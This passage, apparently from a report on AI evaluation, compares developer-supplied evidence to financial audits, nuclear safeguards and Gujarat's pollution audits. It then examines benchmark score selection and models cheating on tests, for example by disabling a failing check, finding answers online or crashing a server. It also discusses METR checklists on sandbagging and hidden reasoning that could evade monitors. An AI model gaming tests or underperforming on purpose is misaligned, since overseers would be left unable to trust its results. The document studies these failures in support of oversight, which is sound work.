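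A third type of request asks for an answer only if the recipient disagrees. Silence might mean that the balance is right or that nobody opened the letter, so the PCAOB doesn't accept these requests alone as sufficient evidence.

The auditor sends the request directly to the bank and receives the answer directly from it. If the bank replies to the company by mistake, the auditor must ask the bank to resend the reply to the auditor. A spoken answer alone doesn't count. The auditor also looks for signs of tampering, such as an unfamiliar return address, a missing signature, or no trace of the original request.

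If no reply comes, the auditor follows up and then looks for other evidence, such as the balance shown on the bank's own secure website. The rules are stricter for cash than for money that customers owe. An auditor whose past requests to customers went unanswered may rely on indirect evidence of those debts, such as later payments and shipping documents. For cash that someone else holds, the auditor should either get confirmation or look directly at the holder's information. EY reportedly did neither with Wirecard's bank in Singapore.

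Many confirmations now pass through electronic platforms. An auditor must not use a platform whose controls the audited company could override. By that test, an AI evaluator who reaches a model only through the developer's servers is using an unsuitable channel, though it may be the only one available.

### Testing the company's own figures

Auditors have to use a company's internal data because no outsider has most of what the company knows about itself. Under AS 1105, they must test whether the data are accurate and complete, or test the company's controls over accuracy and completeness. They must also judge whether the data are precise and detailed enough for the audit.

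Accuracy and completeness need tests that run in opposite directions. Suppose a company gives its auditor a list of unpaid customer invoices. The auditor worries that some of the sales never happened, so she picks invoices from the list and looks for a delivery that matches each one. The company also gives her a list of its debts, and she worries that some are missing. Picking debts from this list can't reveal the missing ones, so she has to start from another source, such as supplier statements, and check whether each debt appears on the list.

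Auditors sometimes receive outside documents through the company they are auditing, such as a bank statement that the finance department forwards as a file. Under an addition to AS 1105, auditors must find out where the company got the file and how it handled it, then test either whether the company changed the file or whether its controls would have prevented changes. The requirement applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025).

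Auditors don't always do this work well. Seventeen per cent of the deficiencies the PCAOB identified in its inspections for 2021 and 2022 involved too little testing of the accuracy and completeness of data, or of the controls over that data.

### Correct declarations and complete ones

Nuclear inspectors have had to take completeness more seriously than most. Under the usual safeguards agreement, a state without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material and facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The declaration is correct if it accurately describes the material and its amounts, and complete if it omits no material or activities that the state should have declared.

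To check correctness, inspectors compare a facility's records with the state's reports, count and weigh containers, and measure what is inside some of them. Seals and cameras help to show whether anyone moved material between visits. The arithmetic resembles a bank reconciliation:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a hypothetical plant starts the year with 500 kg, receives 120, ships 90 and ends with 527, 3 kg is unaccounted for. Scales and chemical measurements are never exact, so inspectors ask whether measurement error could plausibly explain the difference.

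Nuclear material accounting can't find material that was never recorded. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret enrichment programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared facilities. The inspectors could have balanced those facilities' accounts exactly without discovering the programme.

In 1992 North Korea declared to the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on a single occasion. The agency's analysis of samples suggested that it had done so several times. This gave inspectors good reason to think that some plutonium was missing from the declaration, though the samples couldn't show how much. The agency asked to examine two sites that it suspected held nuclear waste, and North Korea refused.

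The IAEA responded to these experiences with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary agreement under which a state declares more of its nuclear activities and inspectors can visit more places and take environmental samples. Inspectors also study satellite images and trade information. In its annual conclusions, the agency can say that *all* of a state's nuclear material stayed in peaceful use only if the protocol is in force there and the agency has finished a broader evaluation. Otherwise, it concludes at most that the *declared* material did. Even the broader conclusion is a judgement, because inspections cannot prove that a state has no undeclared material.

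### How many records to check

A certifier with a large file can rarely check every record. Suppose that 5 per cent of the records are false and the certifier checks 20 at random. Each record has a 95 per cent chance of being true, so the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

There is therefore a 36 per cent chance that all 20 are true and the certifier notices nothing. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a false record, the certifier needs the smallest *n* for which 0.95^*n* is below 0.05, which is 59. The number rises quickly as false records become rarer:

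| False records in the file | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Once a file is large, its exact size hardly matters. Checking 59 records works about as well in a file of 10,000 as in one of a million. The odds of finding a false record are slightly better in a small file. If five of 100 records are false, checking 20 will turn up at least one false record about 68 per cent of the time.

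If 59 random checks find no false records, the certifier has good evidence that fewer than about 5 per cent of the records are false. Some may still be false, and even one could matter. For example, 59 checks would very likely miss one invented safety test among 1,000 genuine ones.

The calculation also assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. If a check exposes a false record only half the time, the probability that 20 checks find at least one is 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40 per cent. If the source will vouch for every false record, the probability is zero however many records the certifier checks.

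The calculation fails if the applicant picks the sample. An applicant who knows which 50 of 1,000 records are false will hand over 20 from the other 950, and the chance of finding a false one falls from 64 per cent to zero. Under AS 1105, auditors can't project results to the whole population even from items they picked themselves for a reason, such as every invoice above a certain amount. Picking suspicious items is often the best way to find a fraud, but it gives no estimate of how common fraud is.

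Random selection can't catch a record that the applicant never entered. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 tests and leaves the 50 that went badly out of the file. The remaining 950 records are all true, so a certifier could check every one and find nothing wrong. The sampling formula becomes useful again only if the certifier samples from a list the laboratory didn't compile for the purpose, such as electricity meter readings or the booking log for the test equipment. If 5 per cent of the bookings have no matching result, a random sample of 59 bookings will probably include at least one of them.

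### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Random checks can also deter people from lying. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of being measured again, the chance that at least one is remeasured is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent. Some of the best evidence on whether people respond to odds like these comes from Gujarat.

From 1996, many polluting plants in Gujarat, India, had to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The system had safeguards on paper: the board recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its certification.

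Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, while an honest audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. Most of the plants were textile plants, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system. They studied all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat over two years, 2009 and 2010. Random assignment put 233 plants in the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

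- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of payment from the plant.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

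Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took unannounced repeat measurements at a sample of plants in the old system. The auditors there did not know this might happen, so comparing their measurements with the colleges' showed how they behaved when they expected nobody to check.

The auditors had been reporting falsely on a large scale. For particulate matter, a common air pollutant, they reported 93 per cent of plants within the legal limit, including 73 per cent of plants at between 75 and 100 per cent of it. Repeat measurements put only 19 per cent of plants in that range and 59 per cent over the limit. The bunching in the auditors' reports is therefore not explained by plants saving money by cleaning up just enough to comply.

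Under the old system, about 56 per cent of the repeat readings across all pollutants were within the limits, and the auditors' reports overstated that share by 29 percentage points. The new system reduced the overstatement by 23 points, or about 80 per cent, but some false reporting continued. Auditors still reported 39 per cent of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the repeat readings.

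Duflo and colleagues tested whether the new system had simply attracted more honest firms by looking at the 15 firms that worked in both systems during the second year. The same firm's reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance in the new system than in the old one. This is fairly strong evidence that the incentives changed what auditors did, though the estimates are less precise when the researchers compare each firm's reports directly with the repeat measurements.

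### Emissions and the limits of the result

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution and many of them stayed over the limit. The board's penalties probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold. Honest reports seem to have reduced pollution where the regulator was likely to act on them.

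The result for emissions is also less certain than the result for false reports. A few plants in the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces the average effect from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues defend the uncapped figure, saying these plants had a history of violations and other high readings.

The biggest limitation is that the researchers tested the four parts together, so they cannot say how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements or the accuracy bonus. The bonus may have contributed, because reported pollution in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one just when the bonus began. But the bonus began everywhere at once, so another change at the same time could explain the jump.

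Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can go on inventing readings, and one who is checked but still relies on plants for work has a reason to be lenient.

A certifier that adopted only the experiment's repeat measurements, and still let applicants choose and pay their examiners, couldn't count on an 80 per cent reduction in false reports. Similarly, people who argue for changing who pays AI evaluators can't assume that this change alone would have the same effect.

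The reform also didn't get more plants to file reports. Each year, about 30 per cent of plants in the new system submitted no audit, about the same share as in the old one. Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty plants in the old system were among those that submitted none.

Two years may be too short to see how people adapt. The engineering colleges had no history with the auditors they were checking, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the colleges and auditors might eventually collude. They tentatively estimate costs of about $1,300 per plant against benefits of $7,300, but the benefits depend on uncertain assumptions about pollution's harm. The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so a permanent system would need another source.

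Finally, Gujarat's inspectors could return to the same chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutant. An AI evaluator can likewise rerun the developer's test on a saved checkpoint, but cannot go back and measure a training run that ended months ago.

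## How can developer-supplied information mislead an AI evaluator?

An AI developer can mislead an evaluator in much the same ways that Columbia and Volkswagen misled the people checking them, from false records to honest mistakes. Some of this is easier with AI. A developer can test dozens of versions of a model in a few weeks and publish one score. The software around a model can change its score as much as switching to a new model would. A model can also cheat on a test without its developer noticing.

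Most documented cases involve benchmarks, standard sets of tasks on which developers publish scores when they release a model. It is usually clear what the developer did, but much less clear whether it meant to deceive anyone.

### Publishing the best of many variants

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, is a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores. Ignoring ties, the chance that model A beats model B is:

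1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A 17-point lead therefore gives a model about a 52 per cent chance of winning.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined records of about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. To find models that developers were testing privately, they also sampled live contests between January and March 2025 and recorded how the models identified themselves. They counted 27 unnamed variants from Meta, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for models that handle images. Arena published scores for the models that developers released, but not for the variants they dropped.

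This matters because a few thousand votes give a score that is partly luck. If a developer enters *N* variants and publishes only the highest score, that score will on average be higher than a typical variant's:

E[max(s₁, …, s_N)] > E[s_k]

Suppose the variants are identical and their scores vary only by chance, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of 10 scores would then average about 15 points above the true score, and the best of 27 about 20.

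Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by entering two identical copies of a small model without telling Arena they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The researchers' simulations are less useful. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another, and the size of the gain depends on how much the researchers let the variants differ. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had already asked the operators why its model appeared so rarely.

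Arena replied that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so the gap between their scores is ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that sees both scores and publishes the higher one still benefits from the noise.

Arena's better argument is that a released model keeps collecting votes from new visitors, so the advantage from luck shrinks. It estimates that about 11 points remain after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. This seems right about luck, but more votes don't remove real differences between variants, and a developer with 27 variants can release the one whose style most appeals to Arena's visitors. Arena regards this as helping developers find their best model. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that the site's first response didn't address this, because the unpublished scores would help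 people judge how good each company is at building models.

The two sides also disagree about fairness. Arena says it has published its rules on unreleased models since March 2024 and lets any developer test as many variants as its system can handle. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories and suspect that only some developers knew they could test privately. Developers routinely compare many candidates before a release, so neither account shows that Meta or Google set out to deceive anyone.

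In its later leaderboard policy, LMArena (2025) treats a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the model's release. LMArena still shares the results for unreleased models privately with their developers.

To notice this kind of selection, an evaluator would need a list of every variant tested, including the withdrawn ones, with dates and scores. Arena holds that list, so the evaluator wouldn't have to get it from the developer. For most safety tests, no third party keeps such a list. When a developer tests its own model's knowledge of pathogens, the nearest equivalent is the automatic log of test runs on the developer's own computers. A developer that ran this test ten times would be tempted to report the lowest score rather than the highest, because the lowest would make its model look safest.

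### Testing one model and releasing another

When Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it claimed an Arena score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version" (quoted by Willison). That version ranked second on the leaderboard, but Meta had released different weights to the public. Testers soon reported that Maverick did noticeably worse outside the Arena.

Arena's operators responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. That version's answers tended to be long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The operators then tested the public version, which ranked 32nd. The drop in rank somewhat exaggerates the difference between the two versions, because many models on the leaderboard have nearly the same score. The operators said Meta should have made clearer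 that it had customised its entry to appeal to human voters.

Meta left out the important fact that its Arena score belonged to a different model from the one people could download. As heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, Meta's entry did have the word "Experimental" in its name, and Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions.

The best evidence about intent came the following January, when Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that Llama 4's results had been "fudged a little bit". He said the team had raised its scores by running different models on different tests, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. LeCun was leaving to start his own company and criticized Meta's AI operation in the same interview, so he was hardly a neutral witness. If he is right, the team deliberately chose whichever model would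 score best. That would not show that anyone meant readers to confuse the experimental model with the public one, and the label is some evidence that no one did. Meta flatly denied a different accusation, that it had trained Llama 4 on the test questions, and the Arena episode is not evidence either way on that.

In September 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, a modified Meta model that he called the best open model in the world. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, found that the published weights did no better on a standard knowledge test than one of Meta's existing models. Shumer then gave Artificial Analysis access to a private API. The results were much better, though still short of his claims, but the company couldn't confirm which model it was testing. Some users suspected that the API was passing their questions to Anthropic's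 Claude. Shumer's collaborator denied this and later blamed some of the high scores on a bug in the scoring code, which would be an honest error but wouldn't explain everything users reported.

An evaluator could have caught either mismatch by checking a record of exactly which weights produced the score. A developer can create this record by calculating a hash of the weights file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Outsiders can then calculate the hash of the released weights and compare the two. People found the mismatches with Maverick and Reflection 70B quickly because they could download the models. With a closed model, the evaluator would need the developer's record of which checkpoint was behind the API at each moment. Statistical tests of a model's identity may help, but if the developer doesn't disclose a substitution, the evaluator may well have no reason to run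 one.

### Changing the settings

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model could solve just over 25 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI, the research institute that built FrontierMath, tested the public version of o3 the following April and found that it solved about 10 per cent (Dataconomy, 2025).

OpenAI had partly disclosed the reason. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said at the announcement that the score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", according to BusinessGhana. With these settings, the model did far more computation on each problem than usual. OpenAI's published results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. So OpenAI's claim may well have been accurate for the system it ran, and the evidence does not establish deceit. But someone who remembered only the headline score would have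 expected too much from the model they could use.

GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) quotes three possible reasons Epoch gave for the gap. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work), more computation, or a different set of problems. OpenAI's set may have had 180 problems, while Epoch's had 290. The problem set can't be the whole explanation if the larger set included the smaller one. A model that solved 25 per cent of 180 problems would have solved 45 of them, and 45 out of 290 is already 15.5 per cent.

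The model had changed too. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs another benchmark and had tested o3 before its release, said that the public o3 was a different model and that every released version used less computation than the one it had tested. An outsider who saw only the scores of 25 and 10 per cent could not have told how much of the difference came from the model and how much from the settings. There was a similar gap for the smaller o3-mini, which scored 32 per cent in OpenAI's tests and 11 per cent in Epoch's. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch as saying, "We lack full insight into their methods."

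FrontierMath also had a conflict of interest. OpenAI had commissioned and owned the benchmark's 300 core problems and had access to most of the solutions, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the public learned about OpenAI's funding only around the time of the o3 announcement, and that Epoch conceded it should have been more open. None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Epoch's remedy was to prepare 50 more problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. This is a good check because a model that had memorised the other answers should do noticeably worse on the new problems, and Epoch can test for this without any training records.

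In September 2026, ARC Prize measured how much settings alone can affect a model's score. Its benchmark ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar games without instructions, so the model must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, which are the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness let the model carry forward notes that it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserved the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations so that the model could reuse earlier work. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard run cost $26,000 and the adapter run cost $19,000.

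The harness affected Astra's score more than its reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

ARC Prize published two accurate scores for GPT-6 Astra together, 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a custom adapter. OpenAI's launch page featured the 99.9. Many news stories then compared that figure with the 7.8 per cent that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored in the Standard harness. TNW admits making this mistake in its own launch coverage. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7 with 7.8, which is still a very large improvement. Buntz (2026) gave both of Astra's scores on the day of the launch in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect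 with custom adapter*, so a careful reader could have avoided the mistake.

The lower score can also mislead an evaluator. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued in July that the official harness understated what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. A common harness is better for comparing companies, but an evaluator who wants to know whether a model could do something dangerous should care about the best set-up that a determined user could build. A developer that reported only 62.7 per cent to such an evaluator would be telling the truth but understating the model's score by 37 points.

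Small differences in settings can also mislead, even when nobody chose them for that purpose. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs for models to fix, OpenAI for some time reported results on only the 477 tasks it had got working on its own systems, while Anthropic came to report on all 500. A model that solved 350 tasks would score 70 per cent on the full set, but 73.4 per cent on the shorter one if it would have failed all 23 missing tasks.

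To spot any of these differences, the evaluator needs a record of each run's configuration, saved at the time. That includes the checkpoint, the harness, the amount of computation, the tools, the number of attempts per task and the list of tasks. With that record, the evaluator can often rerun the test and find which setting explains the gap.

### Cheating by the model itself

Sometimes a developer reports a score in good faith, but the model got it by cheating. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government evaluator CAISI, count it as cheating when a model exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task works. Calling this cheating does not imply that the model intended to cheat. CAISI's *Background* explains that a test stops measuring the right thing if the solution defeats the evaluator's purpose, whether or not the model understood that purpose.

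CAISI searched its own old transcripts, which record what a model wrote and every command it ran. It had too many for people to read, so it gave AI reviewers a list of known ways to cheat and had them score each transcript, as CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes. People then confirmed each successful case. The results were:

| Test | What the model was supposed to do | How some models cheated | Share of logs |
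|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve a hacking puzzle to find a secret string | Found the answer online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real software bug | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real software bug | Disabled the check that was failing | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Attack a server through a particular flaw | Crashed the server by another method | 4.8% |

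These are lower bounds because the reviewers may have missed some cases. In one CVE-Bench task, the model was supposed to send a specially written request that would trap the server in an endless loop. OpenAI's GPT-4o instead sent random data until the server stopped responding. The scoring program checked only whether the server had stopped responding, so it recorded a success.

Most of the percentages are too small to matter much, but if a model succeeded in 20 per cent of its runs, a cheating rate of 4.8 per cent would account for nearly a quarter of its successes. Scale AI, another evaluator, found that models' performance fell by about 15 per cent when it blocked their access to Hugging Face, where people had posted many of the benchmarks.

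Models tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded. CAISI found that all 14 models it examined on Cybench had tried to guess a secret string at least once, and none ever guessed correctly. More recently, the UK AI Security Institute caught all five models it examined trying to cheat on cyber tests, The Decoder reported in the summer of 2026. The rate of attempts ranged from 7.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The institute found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic had earlier found that more capable models generally cheated more, but they used tasks deliberately made impossible to solve honestly, so the two results may not conflict.

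When the test measures a dangerous ability, cheating usually makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which is the safer mistake. Overestimating the model's ability is less safe when the developer relies on the model being competent, for example at finding security holes in other models' code. Cheating also distorts comparisons between models, because a model that follows the spirit of the instructions will score lower than one that doesn't.

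Correcting a score for cheating can also mislead. A developer might subtract the successes it classed as cheating, but some of those runs may use methods that real attackers use, such as flooding a server until it fails. An evaluator should want to see the excluded runs before agreeing that they don't count.

CAISI could find all this because it had run the tests itself and kept the transcripts. An evaluator who receives only the developer's score, such as "the model solved 12 of 40 tasks", could not detect any of it from that score. They would also need the transcripts, the scoring code, and a record of which websites the model could reach.

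### What developers say in confidence

All of these cases involve public scores, so outsiders could expose them by rerunning the test, downloading the weights or studying contests on a public website. Outsiders can't check a developer's answer to a confidential questionnaire in these ways, and often the evaluator can't either.

There is therefore very little evidence on how often developers privately make false statements to evaluators. Most known errors are ones that the developer corrected or that an evaluator happened to notice. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one, and Anthropic has had to correct a statement about chain-of-thought training. Neither case shows intent to deceive. But the lack of exposed lies is only weak evidence of honesty, because few people are in a position to expose one.

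A developer's record of exaggerating benchmark scores is a poor guide to its answers on a confidential safety questionnaire. A company wants its model to look capable when advertising it, but when answering a safety evaluator it may want the model to look harmless, or may want to look well prepared for the harm the model could do. The reader matters too, since a developer might take more care with an evaluator who can ask follow-up questions, or less care because no rival will see the answer. I don't expect either effect to show up in benchmark scores.

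### Drawing too broad a conclusion

An evaluator can also go wrong when everything the developer supplied is true and correctly understood, by examining one part of a company and treating the result as if it described the whole. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an abstraction error and lists four ways it happens.

"Portfolio blindness" is judging a company by its most visible or best-behaved system. A large developer has many models, including unfinished checkpoints, versions built for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An evaluator could correctly find that the public chatbot is well controlled and never hear about an internal agent that can change the company's code. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face shows that the riskier system may not be the one on sale.

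To notice the gap, the evaluator would need an inventory of every model, where it runs and what permissions it has. The developer writes that inventory and could leave something out. Brundage and colleagues suggest also looking at how the company uses its computing hardware. If the listed models account for only 80 per cent of the computing the company used last month, the evaluator can ask what the other 20 per cent was used for. The discrepancy might come from a secret project or, more likely, poor bookkeeping, but both are worth knowing about.

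Settings can also change after the test, which Brundage and colleagues call "configuration drift". A developer might test a model with a strict filter and later relax the filter because it annoyed customers, or it might give the model a new tool, such as web access. A hash would confirm that the model's weights were unchanged, but the evaluator's conclusion might no longer hold. An AI developer can create this kind of mismatch by improving its product every week, without designing software to switch settings for a test as Volkswagen did.

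The evaluator needs a dated log of changes to the live system, covering its system prompts, filters, tools and monitoring thresholds. It also needs to know that the system it tested had the same settings as the live one at the time of testing. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to state the conditions under which a finding holds and withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. That seems sensible, though somebody has to decide which of many small changes matter, and the developer will usually be the first to know about them.

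Testing a model alone can mislead an evaluator about the risk of the whole system, because parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together. Suppose a model refuses to write a program that steals passwords. A user could ask it in one conversation for code that reads a browser's saved data, and in another for code that sends a file to a remote server. Each request has innocent uses, so a filter that examines one conversation at a time would flag neither. Testing the model alone can also overstate risk, since a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls.

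Reports on each component, however good, aren't enough to find a problem that comes from how the components work together. The evaluator also needs a description of how the parts connect, including which tools an agent can use and what data the monitors can access, and tests of the assembled system on long, realistic tasks. Logs from actual use would help too, because users will have tried combinations that nobody thought to test.

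Finally, a company may protect its public product well but leave its own secrets poorly guarded. An evaluator might find that the API requires a login, limits how many questions a user can ask and watches for abuse. Those protections wouldn't stop a thief from copying the weights from a poorly guarded internal server and running the model without them. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen, and they suspect there are other thefts the public doesn't know about.

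To catch this, an evaluator would ask where the company stores its weights, who can copy them, and what the access logs show. It would also ask for the results of security testers' attempts to break into the internal systems. These records are some of the most sensitive a developer has, since a leaked list of weak points would help anyone trying to steal the weights.

Brundage and colleagues say that these errors are not rare and conclude that evaluators should study the company as a whole. Their reasoning about each error is convincing, but they don't count how often evaluators have made them, and they acknowledge that studying a whole company is hard in practice. An evaluator with three weeks and access to one model can't do that, but it can ask the developer which other systems exist and how the live settings differ from the tested ones. From the answers, it can at least judge how widely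 its findings might apply.

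## How do AI evaluators check what developers tell them?

Evaluators check most of a developer's statements by asking more questions. They send a written list, compare the answers with their other evidence, and follow up when an answer seems inadequate. Occasionally they interview staff. In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers also spent six days at OpenAI studying raw records of what its agents had done. METR took part in all of this and has been fairly open about which answers it could not verify, so its reports are a good source on what such checking catches.

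### METR's assurance checklist

When METR tests a model, it usually wants to know the most the model could do, but a test shows only what the model did on that occasion. To treat that result as the model's limit, METR has to assume that nothing held the model back. METR first asked a developer about these assumptions in the summer of 2025, in the checklist that OpenAI answered for GPT-5.

METR did not publish the exact wording of that first checklist. Sato, replying on METR's behalf to readers on the forum LessWrong, listed the checklist's "specific language" among the redactions and said that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. But METR soon sent a similar list to Anthropic, and it printed that one in full in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For each assumption, Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm it and briefly explain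 why. These are the main items, with the reason each one matters:

| What the developer confirms | What could go wrong if it is false |
|---|---|
| No training silently reduced a dangerous ability, or would predictably have done so | A low score could come from suppression, not inability |
| The model has no unusual features that METR doesn't know about, such as learning during use or notes shared between many copies | METR would be testing a weaker system than the one the company has |
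| The model does not do especially large amounts of computation between one piece of visible text and the next | The model could work out a plan without writing any of it down |
| The chain of thought is unaltered, and nobody trained it to look acceptable | Innocent-looking reasoning would be poor evidence of innocent behaviour |
| Nobody saw the model underperform on purpose at any point in training, and the developer ran monitoring that should have caught it | Low scores could be deliberate |
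| METR's access is good enough to match the best performance the developer has seen, with the same tools and settings | METR would underestimate the model |
| The developer knows nothing else that researchers would consider essential | The problem could be one that METR didn't think to ask about |

All of these items guard against concluding that a model can't do something when it can. Suppose a model fails every task that takes a skilled programmer a full day. Those failures are reassuring if METR had the best tools and nobody had trained the model to fail, but much less so if OpenAI's own staff had a tool that doubled the model's success rate.

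Several items cover only what the developer knows, so a company that has never looked for a reason to distrust the results can truthfully confirm that it knows of none. METR partly closed this gap in the item on deliberate underperformance, which requires the company to confirm both that it ran suitable monitoring and that it saw no sign of the behavior. Other items could be improved in the same way. Even then, a completed checklist would have the same weakness as the letter that auditors obtain from a company's managers, because both rely on the word of the party being checked.

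### Answers that METR assumed were true

In November 2025 METR used the checklist again for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model. It sent the questions on 5 November and received answers to the most critical ones five days later. This time it published a summary of the answers next to the assumptions they supported. For example, METR assumed that training had given the model no incentive to hide relevant information. OpenAI supported this assumption by stating that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities and that there was no direct training pressure on the model to conceal misaligned reasoning. METR wrote that it had "not independently verified these statements" and was assuming they were true.

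Some of OpenAI's statements fitted METR's own results. OpenAI said that the abilities METR measured were in line with the growth in the computation used for training. METR found that the model could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 42 minutes, up from 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, which was close to the existing trend. OpenAI also said that it had shared any technique it knew of that would drastically improve performance. METR tried the obvious alternative to its usual set-up, OpenAI's own Codex software, and the model seemed to do worse, though a hidden technique could still exist.

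In another check, METR used an AI monitor and human readers to look for deliberate underperformance in 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning, and found none. The monitor had earlier caught 79 per cent of artificial examples. But if OpenAI had trained the model not to write down thoughts about underperforming, the transcripts might have looked the same. So the result is good evidence only if OpenAI's statement about training is true, and the transcripts can't establish that, although the check was supposed to support the statement.

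METR had even less evidence when it forecast what OpenAI's models might do over the next six months. It needed to know how long before release OpenAI might have had a similarly capable model in private use. METR guessed 60 days, and OpenAI then supplied confidential information that made METR more confident in its forecast. The report gives the forecast, which puts an upper limit of 20 hours on the length of tasks a model could complete half the time, but readers can't see the information OpenAI supplied.

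On 11 November, OpenAI told METR that the checkpoint METR had been testing for four days was the final one. The next day, OpenAI volunteered that a bug might have affected the results and said that METR should ideally rerun the tests. METR did, and sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days after the warning. If OpenAI had not mentioned the bug, METR might have published wrong results because of a problem it had no way of knowing about.

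Despite these weaknesses, a checklist is better than nothing. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* marks its evaluations of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 as having "no company involvement". In such cases, the evaluator has to make the same assumptions without anyone confirming them.

### Anthropic's pilot report

Anthropic filled in its checklist as part of a longer review. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had judged the risk of the company's models taking misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". They argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation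 to another.

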